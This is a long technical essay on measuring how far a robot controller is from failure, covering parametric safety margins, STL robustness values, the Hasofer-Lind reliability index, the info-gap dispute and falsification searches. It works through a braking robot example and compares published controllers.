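For a walking robot, the distance to failure can be the smallest change in the robot's parameters that stops it from recovering from a given push. Fisher (2025), in *Computing Safety Margins of Parameterized Nonlinear Systems for Vulnerability Assessment*, fixes one disturbance, such as a particular push on a humanoid's torso or a short circuit in a power grid. The recovery region contains all parameter values with which the system returns to its resting state after that disturbance. The safety margin is the distance from the nominal parameters to the edge of that region.

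Fisher's small example has the same equations as a damped pendulum with a constant torque. The disturbance removes the restoring force for 0.8 s. Whether the pendulum then returns to rest depends on the strength of the restoring force and on the torque. The margin is the smallest change in these two numbers that keeps the pendulum from returning to rest.

If the parameter *p* is a disturbance that moves the robot's state from *x*₀ to *x*₀ + *p*, the safety margin reduces to an older measure, the distance from *x*₀ to the edge of the region of attraction. This region is the set of starting states from which the closed loop returns to its resting state, so the robot recovers if *x*₀ + *p* lies inside it.

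*Determining Disturbance Recovery Conditions by Inverse Sensitivity Minimization* (Fisher and Hiskens, 2025) gives another special case, in which the only parameter is how long a short circuit lasts. The margin is how much longer the grid could withstand it. For a walking robot, the same calculation would show how much longer a push of fixed strength and direction could last before the robot fell. A push from another direction would need its own margin.

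### The output margin is a different quantity

A program can search for failures automatically only if it can check the requirement. Zhang and colleagues write requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for statements about measurements over time. A basic statement compares a measurement with a threshold, as in "the gap to the obstacle is above zero". The operators *always*, *eventually* and *until* specify when a statement must hold, and can include a time window. For example, "the vehicle must stop within 3 seconds" is written as "eventually, between 0 and 3 s, the speed is below a small threshold".

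Every STL formula also has a numerical value. For a basic statement, it is the amount by which the measurement clears the threshold. *And* takes the smaller of two values, *or* takes the larger, and *not* reverses the sign. *Always* takes the lowest value in the time window and *eventually* the highest. A negative value means the run violated the requirement. For "always, the gap is above zero", the braking robot's nominal run has a value of 0.46, because the gap shrinks to 0.46 m and stays there.

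Most papers call this number the robustness value, but it is an output margin, like the gap in the brake test. Zhang and colleagues renamed it the STL satisfaction value in their 2023 paper to avoid confusion. The value can also mix units. Their requirement for the pole on the cart limits an angle and a position, so its value is the smaller of an angle and a length.

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, treat a recorded run as a curve and define its robustness degree as the radius of the widest tube around it in which every other curve also meets the requirement. The STL rules give a value that is never larger than this radius. But the robot may be unable to produce most of the curves in the tube. Saoud and colleagues object that this kind of robustness does not account for the dynamics, through which real disturbances act.

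The output margin and the distance to the nearest failure can rank two robots in opposite order. A faster robot moves at 4 m/s and detects the obstacle 2.5 m ahead, with the same nominal friction and delay as before. It stops after 1.76 m, so its output margin is 0.74 m, 60% more than the slower robot's 0.46 m. But its nearest failure, at a friction of 0.42 and a delay of 0.139 s, is only 1.97 units from nominal, about 40% closer than the slower robot's 3.23 units. At twice the speed, the same loss of friction adds four times as much to the stopping distance.

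The gentle controller from the first section has less than a quarter of the original controller's output margin, but the same distance to failure in friction and delay.

We can convert an output margin into a distance if we know how strongly the outcome responds to a change in conditions. In Fainekos and Pappas's version, a run still meets the requirement if a bounded disturbance moves it by less than the radius of the tube. But the bound on the response has to hold all the way to the failure. Near the nominal condition, the slower robot's stopping distance grows by 5.7 cm per unit of lost friction and by 10 cm per unit of delay. Extrapolating from these rates puts the nearest failure at 4.0 units, mostly through a longer delay. The nearest failure is actually at 3.23 units, mostly through lower friction, because each further loss of friction adds more to the stopping distance than the one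 before.

### Units and norms

The distance of 3.23 depends on treating 0.05 s of delay as equivalent to 0.1 of friction. Another engineer might choose 0.1 s of delay instead, or scale each parameter by half its everyday range (0.05 for friction and 0.02 s for delay). They might also choose another norm, such as the maximum norm, which counts only the largest scaled change, or the sum norm, which adds up the scaled changes without squaring them.

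| Friction unit | Delay unit (s) | Norm | Friction at nearest failure | Delay at nearest failure (s) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | Euclidean | 0.307 | 0.168 | 3.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Euclidean | 0.524 | 0.305 | 2.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | Euclidean | 0.283 | 0.140 | 6.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | maximum | 0.362 | 0.219 | 2.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | sum | 0.255 | 0.100 | 3.45 |

The controller is the same in every row, but the robot fails mainly because it reacts late in the second row and only because the floor is slippery in the last, so the advice to the designer changes too. Using a delay unit of 0.1 s also reverses the order of the two failing rows in the earlier table.

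Engineers usually divide each parameter by a scale that reflects how uncertain it is. Crespo and colleagues did this for the masses and the spring. They admit that their scales are subjective, but note that the inflated region lies wholly outside the failure set whatever the scales. Each row of the table above likewise describes a different region around the nominal point, and the robot stops in time everywhere inside each region. The choice of scales determines which safe region the engineer reports, so two controllers are comparable only if the engineer uses the same scales for both.

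Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, derive some of their scales from measurements. They tested policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated arm. For the arm's starting pose, the unit comes from the spacing between the starting positions in the LIBERO tasks. For motor errors, they replayed a fixed list of commands, measured how far the hand strayed from its path, and set the scale so that 2, 4 and 8 units correspond to deviations of about 10, 20 and 40 mm. On this scale, a lag of 130 ms and a gain error of 8.3% both count as 8 units. They found no such scale for rewording the instruction and treated it as a category, so it has no distance from nominal.

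Crespo and colleagues offer a choice of norm, which makes the set of allowed parameter changes either a ball or a box. A ball limits the combined change, so a large change in friction leaves little room for a change in delay, and several large changes at once count as a bigger deviation than one alone. A box, which corresponds to the maximum norm, lets each parameter reach its own limit regardless of the others. This suits an engineer who has a separate tolerance for each part.

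The choice of norm affects how we read the results for combined changes. With all six kinds of change combined at the mildest level, 75% of one policy's failures occurred in cases where it had coped with each change separately. Each of the five measurable changes had a size of 2. By the maximum norm, the combination also has a size of 2, so it is no farther from nominal than the single changes. By the Euclidean norm, its size is about 4.5, so the failures are less surprising.

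Sawada and Kasahara also found cases where a policy failed under one of the six changes but succeeded under all six together. A controller that fails at one distance may therefore work again at a larger one.

The distance also depends on the number of parameters tested. If an engineer adds a parameter and keeps the units of the others, the distance can only shrink or stay the same, because every failure already found is still at the same distance and new ones may be closer. A distance from a test of two parameters is therefore not comparable with one from a test of six, even for the same controller.

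### The nominal point and the permitted deviations

Measuring from the nominal condition is useful only if the robot operates under similar conditions. If the warehouse floor has a friction of 0.5 instead of 0.6, the braking robot's nearest failure is 2.31 units away instead of 3.23. A policy trained under a range of conditions has no single nominal point, so the middle of the range is a natural substitute.

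Some points in the parameter space describe impossible robots, such as one with a negative mass, and a failure found there is useless. Crespo and colleagues therefore add constraints such as "mass above zero" to the minimisation. For systems with a finite number of states, *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) likewise uses a constraint to remove physically impossible deviations. Such constraints can only lengthen the distance, so they need a good justification. For example, an engineer who rules out wet floors will report a larger margin than one who allows them.

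Every search also has outer limits. If a search could find every failure within its limits and found none, the nearest failure is at least as far away as the nearest limit, but the distance is not necessarily infinite.

The distance to failure can be meaningless if failure is defined too narrowly. If only collisions count, a robot that never leaves its charging station has an infinite distance to failure because it never hits an obstacle. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by counting a run as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its safety allowance.

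### When the same conditions only sometimes cause failure

So far, each set of conditions has either always caused a failure or never caused one. With random noise or a random starting position, the same friction and delay may lead to a collision in one run and a safe stop in the next. Whoever defines the failure set then has to decide how many runs must fail for a condition to be included.

Zhang and colleagues use a strict rule that counts a condition as a failure if even one possible run under it fails. This suits requirements where one failure is a disaster, but it works only if the noise is bounded. Noise that follows a bell curve has no upper limit, so some run could in principle fail even under the nominal condition, and the strict distance would be zero. A simulation with a limited number of runs usually misses such rare failures, so the distance found depends partly on how long the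 search ran.

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) instead draws the boundary where a robot arm succeeds in half its attempts to pick up and place an object. In a formula fitted to simulated runs, this boundary lies at a friction of 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object. A 50% success rate is convenient for locating the change from mostly success to mostly failure, but it is far too lenient as a safety limit. Kim's own deployment test requires 92% of grasps to succeed.

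GS and colleagues set a threshold for the failure rate that the user can accept, such as 5%. Because the number of runs is limited, they use the observed failures to calculate an upper bound on the true failure rate at a chosen confidence level. A condition passes only if this bound is below the threshold. At 90% confidence and a 5% threshold, passing takes 45 runs without a failure, or 77 runs with one. After 20 runs without a failure, the bound is still 10.9%, so a test that short would reject every condition, including the nominal one. Too few runs therefore make the distance look shorter than it is, which is safer than making it look longer.

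Suppose the friction in each run of the braking robot is equally likely to lie anywhere within 0.05 of its average, while the delay stays at 0.1 s. Under the strict rule, the condition counts as failing once the average falls by 2.95 units. With a threshold of 5%, the average has to fall by 3.00 units, and with a threshold of 50%, by 3.45. The rules differ by at most half a unit because the friction varies by at most half a unit from its average. If the friction varied twice as much, the difference would double.

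## How does that distance relate to the chance of failure under noise?

The distance to the nearest failure is how far conditions must move before the controller fails. To know how often they move that far, we also need a probability for every deviation. Around 1970, structural engineers worked out how this distance relates to the chance of failure for structures whose loads and strengths are uncertain. Their method applies to robots almost unchanged.

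### The reliability index

Suppose the braking robot's friction and delay follow independent bell curves. Friction has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and delay has a mean of 0.1 s and a standard deviation of 0.05 s. These standard deviations are the first units from the previous section. The delay is negative in 2.3% of draws, which is physically impossible but hardly affects the result, because the robot fails when the delay is long.

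In 1969, Cornell proposed an early index that divides the average output margin by its standard deviation. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) notes that this amounts to a linear approximation around the average conditions. The braking robot has 0.46 m to spare with a standard deviation of about 0.115 m, so its index is 4.0. But an engineer could also write the requirement in terms of friction, which must exceed 0.204 / (1 − 2*t*) for the robot to stop in time. The margin is then 0.345 with a standard deviation of about 0.105, and the index drops to 3.3. The robot fails under the same conditions in both versions, so the index differs only because the engineer wrote the requirement differently.

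Hasofer and Lind removed this ambiguity in 1974 by measuring the distance among the conditions instead of on the outcome. The engineer first converts the uncertain quantities into independent standard normal variables, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For independent bell curves this means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Other distributions need a conversion that preserves probabilities, so that a friction value with 1% of floors below it becomes −2.33, the standard normal value with 1% of draws below it. The reliability index β is then the distance from the origin to the nearest failing point:

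β = minimum of ‖*u*‖ over all *u* in the failure set

where *u* is the list of converted quantities. Rewriting the requirement leaves the failure set where it was, so β does not change. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) gives this as an important reason why engineers adopted the index.

The reliability index, β, is the distance to failure measured in standard deviations. For the braking robot, β is 3.23, the same as the distance in the previous section. If we have measured how much delay and friction vary, we can use their standard deviations to work out how much extra delay counts as much as a given loss of friction.

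### From a distance to a probability

The usual estimate replaces the edge of the failure set with a straight line that touches it at the nearest failing point. With more than two quantities, the line becomes a plane. Only movement towards that line can then cause a failure, and movement in any single direction is itself standard normal. The first-order estimate is therefore

chance of failure ≈ Φ(−β)

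where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. For the braking robot this gives 0.06%. Integrating over all combinations of friction and delay gives 0.08%, because the real edge bends around the nominal point and the failure set is larger than the straight line suggests. Cornell's index of 4.0 would have given 0.003%.

The estimate is often close. In an example with β = 2.74 from *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025), the formula gives a failure probability of 0.307%, and ten million simulated draws give 0.287%. According to the same paper, the estimate is less accurate if the edge curves strongly near the nearest failure or if there are several nearest failures.

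The estimated chance of failure can also be badly wrong if the search stops at a failure that is not the nearest. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* describes a system with two components, one of which fails 5 standard deviations from the origin and the other 4 standard deviations away in a different direction. A search method that moved towards failure in stages found only the farther failure. It estimated the chance of failure as about 3 in 10 million, when the true figure was about 3 in 100,000.

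Crespo and colleagues derive an upper bound that does not depend on the shape of the failure set. No failure lies within a distance β of the origin, so the chance of failure cannot exceed the chance that a random draw lands farther out than β. The distance of such a draw from the origin follows the chi distribution. If the number *n* of uncertain quantities is even, the bound is

exp(−β²/2) × [1 + β²/2 + (β²/2)²/2! + … + (β²/2)^(*n*/2 − 1)/(*n*/2 − 1)!]

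With two quantities, only the first term in the brackets remains, and the bound for the braking robot is exp(−5.22), or 0.54%, nearly nine times the estimate. The bound is guaranteed only if the distributions are right and the search has found the nearest failure.

The safe ball also reduces the number of simulations an engineer needs to estimate the chance of failure. Crespo and colleagues skip every random draw that lands inside the ball, because they already know the controller succeeds there. For the braking robot, only one draw in 184 needs a simulation.

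The bound soon loses its value as the number of uncertain quantities grows. Here β stays at 3.23 throughout:

| Uncertain quantities | Typical distance of a random draw | First-order estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.06% | 0.54% |
| 6 | 2.4 | 0.06% | 11% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.06% | 40% |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.06% | 96% |

Each quantity adds its own variation, so a typical draw of *n* quantities lies about √*n* from the origin. With 20 quantities, only 4% of draws fall inside the ball, closer to the origin than the nearest failure. Knowing that the ball is safe reveals almost nothing about the other 96%. If the controller fails everywhere outside the ball, the chance of failure is 96%. If it fails only beyond a flat edge, the chance is 0.06%, and if it fails only in one small pocket, the chance is close to zero.

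A safe box gives a tighter bound here than a safe ball. If an engineer can show that the controller still works when all 20 quantities stray by up to 3.23 standard deviations at the same time, the bound on the chance of failure drops from 96% to 2.4%. Showing that the box is safe is a far stronger claim about the controller, because its corners lie 14.4 standard deviations from the origin. The maximum norm from the previous section measures the size of the largest safe box, and it may be the more useful distance to report when there are many parameters.

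The first-order estimate can also become less accurate as the number of random quantities grows. *An efficient surrogate-aided importance sampling framework for reliability analysis* (2020) tests it on the sum of 2, 10 or 50 quantities with skewed distributions, setting the limit so that the reliability stays roughly the same in each case. The estimate fails with many quantities because converting skewed quantities into standard normal ones strongly curves the edge of the failure set.

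### The nearest failure is the most likely one

The probability density of independent standard normal variables is proportional to exp(−‖*u*‖²/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin and shrinks as that distance grows. The failing point nearest the origin therefore has the highest density of all failing points, which is why *Limit-behavior of a hybrid evolutionary algorithm for the Hasofer-Lind reliability index problem* (2023) calls it the most probable failure point.

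The direction from the origin to the nearest failure shows which quantity contributes most. The braking robot's nearest failure is 2.93 standard deviations away in friction and 1.36 in delay, so friction accounts for 82% of the squared distance and delay for 18%. Structural engineers use such shares to decide which uncertainty matters most. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) derives them from the coordinates of the nearest point.

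People who test autonomous vehicles use the same idea for disturbances that change over time. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure as three separate tasks. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a program learns to add sensor errors that make a simulated truck collide with a nearby vehicle. Its reward at each time step is the logarithm of the probability of the error it has just added, and it receives a penalty if the run ends without a collision. If the errors are independent and Gaussian (bell-curve), those logarithms add up to a constant minus half the squared Euclidean norm of the whole sequence, with each error measured in standard deviations. Among sequences that cause a collision,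 the one with the highest total reward is therefore the nearest failure in that norm.

With other kinds of noise, the nearest failure may not be the most likely one. If every disturbance up to some limit is equally likely, for example, so is every failure within that limit. Even when the nearest failure is the most likely single point, most failures can occur much farther out. Suppose that 20 quantities vary and the failure set has a flat edge 3.23 standard deviations from the origin. Failures found in random testing then typically lie about 5.6 standard deviations out, because ordinary variation in the 19 directions parallel to the edge adds to their distance. Using the nearest failure seen in a batch of random tests as the distance to failure would therefore overstate that distance considerably.

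### Why random noise seldom finds a nearby failure

In the previous section, an alternating disturbance of 1 cm per step was enough to push the line-following robot to its limit of 10 cm. If the disturbances are instead random and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, they rarely alternate for long. Their effects mostly cancel out, and the robot's error has a standard deviation of only 2.3 cm. The limit is then 4.36 standard deviations away, and the chance of reaching it within 100 steps is at most 0.13%.

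The failing sequence with the smallest Euclidean norm, 4.36 cm, alternates in sign and grows until the last disturbance is 1.9 cm. A typical random sequence of 100 disturbances has a norm of 10 cm, more than twice as large, but it almost never causes a failure because it is spread over 100 directions, only one of which is harmful.

Image classifiers, the programs that name the object in a picture, show the same effect on a larger scale. Tiny changes to a picture, which an attacker chooses with care, can make a classifier misname it even though it copes well with much larger random noise. Many researchers found this surprising. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that it is what we should expect. For a linear classifier the first-order formula is exact, and it also works in reverse. If Gaussian noise with standard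 deviation σ in every pixel value causes errors at a rate *p* below one half, then

distance to the nearest error = −σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The small colour pictures they used have 3,072 pixel values, so the noise itself typically has a size of 5.54. The nearest error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy picture.

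Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula holds for them. For each picture, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with an algorithm that follows the slope of the classifier's output. Most pictures lay close to the line that the formula predicts. Training on noisy pictures increased both the tolerable noise and the distance to the nearest error, and so did training on deliberately altered pictures.

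They also compare their networks with a theorem that holds for failure sets of any shape. If Gaussian noise causes failures at a rate *p* below one half, then at least half of all noisy cases lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*) of a failure. For example, if a robot's uncertain quantities are standard normal and it fails in 1% of runs, at least half of its runs come within 2.33 standard deviations of a failure, regardless of how many uncertain quantities there are. The theorem does not limit the distance from the nominal condition to the nearest failure, because the failures could surround that point at a greater distance.

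One of the paper's pictures shows that testing with noise can miss much closer errors. Noise made a network mistake a panda for a miniature poodle in 0.1% of cases, from which the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. A search for that particular mistake found one at 0.189, but a search for any mistake found that the network took the panda for an indri, a kind of lemur, at 0.024. There were also exceptions among the networks. One network for handwritten digits had learned to resist small deliberate changes better than before, but it did no better in noise.

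These experiments date from January 2019 and cover image classifiers, which have no closed loop in which one action affects the next reading. I don't expect the numbers to carry over to robot controllers, but the geometry does, because a run with a disturbance at every time step has one dimension per disturbance. Random noise is therefore a poor way to find the nearest failure, and a low failure rate under random noise is weak evidence that the nearest failure is far away.

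### Eleven controllers and several rankings

Crespo and colleagues applied both kinds of measure to the eleven controllers for the two-mass problem, a test case from the 1990 American Control Conference. They gave each of the six uncertain parameters a distribution based on engineering judgement, then estimated how often each controller would violate each requirement. The distributions were wide, with a standard deviation of about 30% for each mass. The loop gain averaged 0.75, a quarter below its nominal value.

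The table shows four of the controllers. Its parametric safety margin and reliability index apply only to stability, and the first-order estimate is calculated from the index.

| Controller | Parametric safety margin | Reliability index | First-order estimate of instability | Sampled instability | Sampled failure to settle in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.562 | 2.37 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 33.3% |
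| W2 | 0.754 | 2.15 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 87.5% |
| W1 | 0.501 | 1.03 | 15.2% | 11.9% | 90.7% |
| B2 | 0.437 | 0.85 | 19.7% | 19.6% | 79.8% |

D has much larger gain and phase margins than W2 (15.1 dB and 57.2 degrees, against 6.0 dB and 34.2 degrees), but a smaller parametric safety margin. D also has the better reliability index, and in sampling it became unstable half as often as W2. The parametric margin and the reliability index both measure distance to the same failure set, but the parametric margin uses subjective scales and a box-shaped norm, while the reliability index uses the assumed distributions and a ball. Which controller is farther from instability therefore depends on how the engineer measures the distance.

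For stability, the first-order estimate is within a factor of 1.6 of the sampled failure rate for all eleven controllers. It is much less accurate for settling time. B2's index of 0.066 for that requirement gives an estimated failure rate of 47%, but B2 failed to settle in time in 80% of draws.

A controller that passes under the nominal condition does not necessarily pass more often under noise than one that fails there. W1 just meets the settling-time requirement at the nominal point and W2 just misses it, yet W2 failed to settle in time less often under noise, by three percentage points. With about 1,000 samples per controller, that difference is only a little more than twice the sampling error, but there is no sign that W1 is better.

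B2 did better overall than its ten competitors on the parametric margin, the reliability index and the sampled failure rate, but it still violated at least one requirement in 87% of draws. Its safety margin allows each mass to change by only 1.9%, far less than the standard deviation of 30%. D exceeded the limit on its commands in every draw, so it always failed despite doing well on stability and settling time.

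Crespo and colleagues call their assessments consistent, which is fair for the choice of B2 but not for how D and W2 rank on stability.

### Does the distance describe only one neighbourhood?

The most persistent objection to this kind of measure comes from a dispute in decision theory over info-gap theory, which Ben-Haim (2010) defends. The theory is for decisions where the probabilities are unknown. It starts from a best estimate and surrounds it with nested sets that grow with a number α. The robustness of a decision is the largest α for which every point in the set gives an acceptable result. If the sets are balls, this largest α is the distance to failure.

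Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, proves that this distance does not depend on the size of the region of uncertainty, as long as the region extends a little beyond the safe set. For example, the braking robot's distance is 3.23 whether the friction of real floors ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 or from 0.05 to 1.2. Sniedovich argues that examining only the conditions around the best estimate makes no sense if that estimate is poor.

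An investment example shows how much the estimate matters. An investor splits a sum between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the best estimates of the two assets' values are 16 and 14, the most robust choice puts three fifths into the first asset and has a radius of 7.2. If the estimates are 20 and 20, the most robust choice is an even split with a radius of 14.1. An investor who has no idea which pair of estimates is better has no reason to prefer either split, even though one has a larger radius.

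The objection also applies to robot controllers. Suppose one controller hits the obstacle on every floor with a friction below 0.30, while another fails only between 0.40 and 0.42, where its wheels judder. With a nominal friction of 0.6 and a unit of 0.1, the first is 3.0 units from failure and the second only 1.8. If the robot works on floors whose friction varies around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the first is also safer, with a failure rate of 0.13% against 1.3%. But if the manufacturer sells the robot to unknown sites with friction anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the first fails on a quarter of that range and the second on a fortieth. Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009) raises the same objection about a decision that fails under most of the possible conditions and still gets the higher robustness.

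Ben-Haim replies that the nested sets usually grow without any outer limit, and that info-gap theory measures how wrong the best estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable, without assuming that the estimate is correct. Answering Sniedovich directly, Ben-Haim (2012) adds in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* that a small robustness justifies confidence only near the model, while a large one justifies it over a wide range of conditions. The analyst has to judge whether the robustness is small or large.

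This reply does not refute the theorem. The sets may be able to grow forever, but the calculation stops at the first failure, so nothing beyond that point affects the answer. The theorem does not make the answer wrong, though. The robot stops in time everywhere within 3.23 units, and if real floors stay within that range, what happens beyond it is irrelevant. Sniedovich accepts that the method can give robust solutions when data and experience support the estimate, but denies that such cases count as severe uncertainty. Sniedovich (2012) therefore directs the objection in *Fooled by Local Robustness* at problems that combine a poor estimate with a vast range of possibilities and no probabilities.

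Much of the dispute is therefore about how good the estimate is, and for robots, engineers can often check this. A warehouse operator, for example, can measure the floor. When a company ships one policy to thousands of homes, the floors differ, so it would do better to compute the distance from several nominal points or map the failure set over the range of homes it expects.

### Which measure suits which question

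When the probabilities of the disturbances are reliable, the chance of failure is the natural measure. If a warehouse's robots make 1,000 such stops a day with a failure rate of 0.08%, the operator can expect about 0.8 collisions a day, a figure that can't be worked out from the distance alone. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that the distribution of disturbances typically comes from real-world data or expert knowledge. A failure probability calculated from a distribution based on neither means little.

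When uncertain quantities have hard limits, Ben-Haim recommends checking the worst case within those limits. If friction never falls below 0.4 and the delay never exceeds 0.2 s, the braking robot stops after at most 0.91 m, so the operator doesn't need the probability of failure or the distance to the nearest failure.

The distance to failure is most useful when there are neither reliable probabilities nor firm limits for the disturbance, or when someone chooses it. An attacker who can distort a sensor reading by a limited amount can choose a distortion that noise would rarely produce. A designer comparing two controllers may also prefer the distance, because under some conditions it ranks them in the same order as the chance of success. Ben-Haim calls robustness a proxy for probability in such cases. One example is a flat failure edge under Gaussian noise, where the chance of failure, Φ(−β),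 always shrinks as β grows. D and W2 show that the proxy can fail when the units of the distance do not match the real variation.

Very small estimates of failure probability are especially suspect. If the braking robot's standard deviations were 0.05 for friction and 0.02 s for delay, its β would be 6.64 and the first-order estimate would be about one in 60 billion. But that estimate uses a normal distribution that fits ordinary floors and doesn't account for spills. If one run in every thousand met a floor wet enough to cause a collision, the true failure rate would be at least one in a thousand.

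Mirer and Ben-Haim (2010), in *Reliability Assessment of Explosive Material Based on Penalty Tests*, measure a distance between probability distributions. In their example, seven samples of an explosive survive a test at an increased load. Assuming a bell curve, they calculate a probability of 0.999995 that the material will not go off at or below its safe load. They then ask how far the true distribution could depart from the assumed one before this probability fell below a required level. If the requirement is 0.999995, the answer is zero, because any adverse error in the curve would put the probability below it. If the requirement is 0.999, the true curve can exceed the assumed one at the safe load by up to 5.5 times the assumed curve's height there. They leave it to the analyst to judge whether that is a lot. An error of that size seems entirely possible, because the safe load lies more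 than four standard deviations below the mean, where seven tests provide almost no information about the curve.

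## How is the nearest failure found?

The edge of the braking robot's failure set has a formula, so an engineer can find the nearest failure with algebra. For a learned policy, the engineer has to simulate the closed loop for every deviation tested. In Kim's simulations of a robot arm that picks up and places objects, one run takes 1 to 15 seconds. Trying 20 values of each of two parameters takes only 400 runs, but Kim varies eight parameters. Trying 20 values of each would take 25.6 billion runs, or about 800 years if each run took a second and they ran one after another.

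A search tests only a tiny part of the possible deviations. Any failure it finds gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest failure, because the nearest failure can't be farther away than that one. The search can't give a lower bound, because a smaller, untested deviation might also cause a failure. A lower bound requires a proof that no deviation up to some size causes a failure.

An engineer can easily tighten an upper bound a little by searching the line between a known failure and nominal. For example, the braking robot hits the obstacle at a friction of 0.4 and a delay of 0.3 s, which is 4.47 units from nominal. The engineer can test the point halfway back to nominal, then keep halving the gap between the last success and the last failure. Seven or eight runs lower the bound to about 3.70 units. This search cannot find the nearest failure, which is 3.23 units from nominal in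 another direction.

### Sweeping along fixed directions

The simplest search increases the deviation along a few chosen directions until the robot fails. *HAFO* (2025) pushes a humanoid robot in eight horizontal directions, raising the force until the robot loses its balance. *ADP* (2026) uses four directions, with pushes that change the robot's speed by 1.5 to 4.5 m/s in steps of 0.5 m/s.

A sweep along eight evenly spaced directions in friction and delay finds a failure of the braking robot at 3.36 units, only 4% farther than the nearest one. Finding the nearest failure is harder with more parameters. If 20 parameters contribute equally to a failure and the edge of the failure set is flat, changing one parameter at a time gives a distance 4.5 times too large, because reaching the nearest failure takes a small change in all 20.

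### Why adding distance to the output margin works badly

Engineers who test vehicles and other machines have long used falsification, an automatic search for conditions or inputs that make a run violate its requirement. A falsification program runs the system, calculates the output margin and picks the next input to lower that margin. The usual measure of search effort is the number of simulations, although *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) counts queries to the controller's neural network instead.

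*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the example of a car whose speed must stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The input is seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. With full throttle for the first three settings and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 within those 20 seconds, so the output margin is 0.4. With full throttle throughout, the speed reaches 120.2 and the margin is −0.2, which is a failure.

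That completes the falsification, but it doesn't give the nearest failure. The last two throttle settings are for about 42 and 50 seconds into the run. Interpolation makes them affect the throttle somewhat earlier, but still well after the first 20 seconds, so they can't influence the result. Raising them from 0 to 100 still makes the change larger.

The output margin is also hard to minimise, because its slope jumps whenever a different moment or part of the requirement becomes the worst. *D4+* (2025) notes that the margin is neither convex nor smooth in the inputs, which rules out many gradient-following methods. A search can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the margin larger even though a failure exists elsewhere.

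To find a nearby failure, one might simply add a price for distance:

score = output margin + *w* × distance

and look for the lowest score. The braking robot shows what goes wrong. Suppose the search covers frictions from 0.2 to 1.0 and delays up to 0.4 s. If *w* is above about 0.20 m per unit, the lowest score is at the nominal condition, where nothing has changed. If *w* is smaller, the lowest score is on the slipperiest floor in the range, at least 4.6 units away. No value of *w* makes the nearest failure the best answer. As the floor gets more slippery, the margin falls faster and faster while the price of distance rises at a steady rate, so the sum is lowest at one end of the range or the other.

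Zhang and colleagues saw the same thing in their experiments. A small deviation that barely violates the requirement scores worse than a large one that violates it badly, so the score doesn't steer the search toward the edge of the failure set.

### One search inside another

They split the search into two layers. The outer search proposes deviations, such as a change in how strongly a car responds to steering. For each deviation, the inner search varies the starting state or other inputs and looks for the run with the lowest output margin. If that margin is negative, the deviation belongs to the failure set. The outer search then uses the margins and distances to choose the next deviations. The inner search is necessary because they count a deviation as a failure if even one run fails, and a deviation that passes from 99 starting states may still fail from the hundredth.

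Both layers use CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that needs no gradients. It draws candidates from a normal distribution, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the ones that scored best.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two-layer search with a one-layer search, which they created by including the distance in the objectives of two existing falsification programs. They ran each method three times on each of six simulated systems. Each run was limited to 10,000 simulations, which the two-layer search divided evenly among 100 deviations. The table shows the distance from nominal to the nearest failure each method found.

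| System | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car driving in a circle (CarCircle) | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Car between two lines (CarRun) | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Cruise control | not possible | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The distances appear to be fractions of each parameter's search range, so they can be compared within a row but not between rows. The one-layer programs could not represent the parameters of the cruise control. The two-layer programs did better on all five other systems, although the difference on the water tank is too small to mean much after three runs.

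The last column gives the cosine similarity between the worst run under the deviation and the worst run under the nominal condition, which the outer search uses as a hint. A value of 1 means that the two runs have the same shape. Zhang and colleagues reason that a policy overfits to its training conditions, so a run that no longer resembles the nominal one is a sign of trouble even if the output margin has hardly changed. On CarRun, two deviations had almost the same distance (0.190 and 0.184) and margin (0.130 and 0.125), but their similarities were 0.900 and 0.995, so the hint steers the search towards the first, less similar one.

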